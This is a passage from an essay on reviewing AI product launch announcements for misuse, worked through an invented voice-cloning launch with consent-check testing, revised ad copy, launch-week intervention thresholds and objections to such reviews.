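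| An author narrates her own audiobook | The voice is another narrator's | Someone sells a recording under the narrator's name |

Next, testers try each variant on the finished product before the company publishes the example. Suppose that they attempt to impersonate the boss 300 times and the consent check fails 18 times, or 6%. The company repairs the check and tests it again, and this time it never fails. That doesn't prove that it never will. When testers see no failures in n independent attempts, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

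upper limit = 3 ÷ n

For 300 attempts, the limit is 1%. At that rate, someone who tries 20 times would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the company should also restrict repeated attempts.

The reviewers then check each advertisement against the company's usage rules and ask whether a customer who did what it shows could lose their account. The joke about the boss fails this test because viewers can't tell that he agreed. Perplexity's quiz advertisements for Comet created a similar conflict.

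The marketing team's draft announcement is:

"Copy any voice in seconds. Maya's boss wouldn't approve her holiday, so she got his voice to do it!"

The reviewers suggest this instead:

"Record your voice once and let it read your scripts. To use someone else's voice, ask them to record their permission in the app."

In the draft, the company tells people that they can copy anyone's voice, makes deception look funny and gives them a scene to imitate. In the revised announcement, it still discloses that the tool can copy other people's voices, but also explains the condition. It replaces the office joke with the author narrating her audiobook. Somebody could still misuse the tool after seeing that video, but they would have to think of the deception themselves.

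The revised announcement is duller, so fewer people will probably share it, including people with good uses for the tool. The patient's story is worth keeping because it may reach others who are about to lose their voices. But a patient who can no longer speak can't pass the consent check, so the company would need staff to verify such requests individually.

The company also has to decide what would make it intervene during launch week. It can set thresholds using a forecast like the one for the hypothetical image editor. For example, it might expect 400 accounts to try to copy a voice without permission that week.

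| Sign during launch week (invented figures) | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 accounts try by the end of the second day | Pause the advertisements | Marketing head or safety officer on duty |
| The consent check fails in more than 2% of attempts | Turn off the copying of other people's voices | Safety officer on duty |
| Many attempts closely resemble a launch example | Replace the example and correct the post | Communications head or safety officer on duty |
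| Someone credibly reports a serious fraud | Suspend the feature while staff investigate | Safety officer on duty |

The people in the last column should be able to act without calling a meeting, and someone should be on duty at night and on holidays. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse when it had no clear policy on them. The Grok surge began around New Year's Eve, and X took more than a week to restrict image generation to paying users.

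A lab wouldn't have to build all of this from scratch. OpenAI already has an incident plan that staff can start after a report from a user, a regulator or the press, and the company could add launch-week thresholds to it.

If the company corrects a post by quoting the harmful example to condemn it, more people will see the example. A short statement of the rule, with a way for victims to report copied voices, would be safer. The company should keep a private copy of the original post and record when it made the change, so it can later check whether misuse fell.

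### Objections to reviewing messages

A cautious review could leave victims and defenders uninformed, because nervous reviewers may cut anything that sounds dangerous. A family that has never heard of voice cloning is more likely to believe a fake call from a relative in trouble. The company can brief banks privately before the launch, but it can't brief every family. It should warn the public when people can protect themselves, for example by hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number. It can do this without demonstrating how convincing a fake call can be. Reviewers should also record what they removed and who might have needed to know it.

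Safety reports have to name dangers, so a review that discouraged this would defeat their purpose. Partnership on AI recognised that discussing misuse could give malicious people a "roadmap", and suggested that authors could submit the full discussion for review but remove parts of it before publication. Similarly, Anthropic may withhold information from its risk reports that people could exploit to cause harm, but it promises to disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. When outside experts review a report, they also judge whether the redactions are reasonable. A lab can therefore report that its tool defeats voice identification without publishing the method. The people who run the launch should have no power to change the finding.

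A review can also become a way of managing the company's image. Solaiman notes that when companies announce a system that outsiders can't use, they can choose unrepresentative examples, such as pictures that show only animals or human silhouettes. Leaving people out of a demonstration gives users fewer harmful ideas to copy, but it also makes the system look safer than it is. Partnership on AI feared that companies might emphasise minor problems to distract from risks in their main business. Records of a review can also serve as court evidence that a company foresaw the harm, which gives staff a reason to write down less.

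To limit these problems, the company could put safety staff, rather than marketing staff, in charge of the review. It could also keep every rejected example as a test for the safeguards and publish how often the safeguards fail. If the company deletes the office joke from its video but never tests whether people can use the product to impersonate their bosses, it has protected its reputation more than the public. Publishing the failure rate would make this harder to hide, though the company could still choose easy tests.

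Executives may ignore the review. Partnership on AI warned that policies lose credibility without support from senior leaders. It also described a case in which an American biosecurity board recommended removing parts of some research. The board reversed its advice after the researchers revised their paper, so nobody learned whether they would have followed the original recommendation.

Labs accept in principle that some rules should bind their leaders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that stop staff, including the chief executive, from bypassing an internal usage policy. Its staff can also report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. A lab could use similar arrangements for posts about new products and require a second person to approve each post. But an internal rule does little to restrain a founder who controls the company and owns the network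 where he posts. In that case, the safety team should assume he will post the riskiest example and prepare the safeguards for it.

Users may also discover harmful uses on their own, as some apparently did with Grok before Musk posted his bikini picture. A review of planned examples will miss uses that none of them suggests. The review can still help if it delays misuse long enough for the company to repair its safeguards. Suppose abusive requests will eventually reach 10,000 a day whatever the company says, but they reach that level on day 2 with the risky announcement and on day 7 with the revised one, with few before then. If the company repairs its safeguards at the start of day 8, it will have received about 60,000 abusive requests in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

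Perhaps the most serious objection is that stronger safeguards would prevent more harm than better messages. The number of revealing images on X fell after X restricted Grok, which supports this. If a company can make only one improvement, it should usually repair a weak safeguard rather than rewrite an advertisement. Partnership on AI also warned that completing a review can lead people to believe they have dealt with every risk, and companies should avoid this false sense of security.

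Much of the review's value, however, comes from finding weak safeguards. In the invented launch, the company wouldn't have discovered that its consent check failed 6% of the time if reviewers hadn't asked how someone might imitate the office joke. Safeguards also can't easily sort some requests, such as those for help with quiz questions, into good and bad. A company that doesn't want to refuse all such requests can at least stop advertising its product as a way to cheat.
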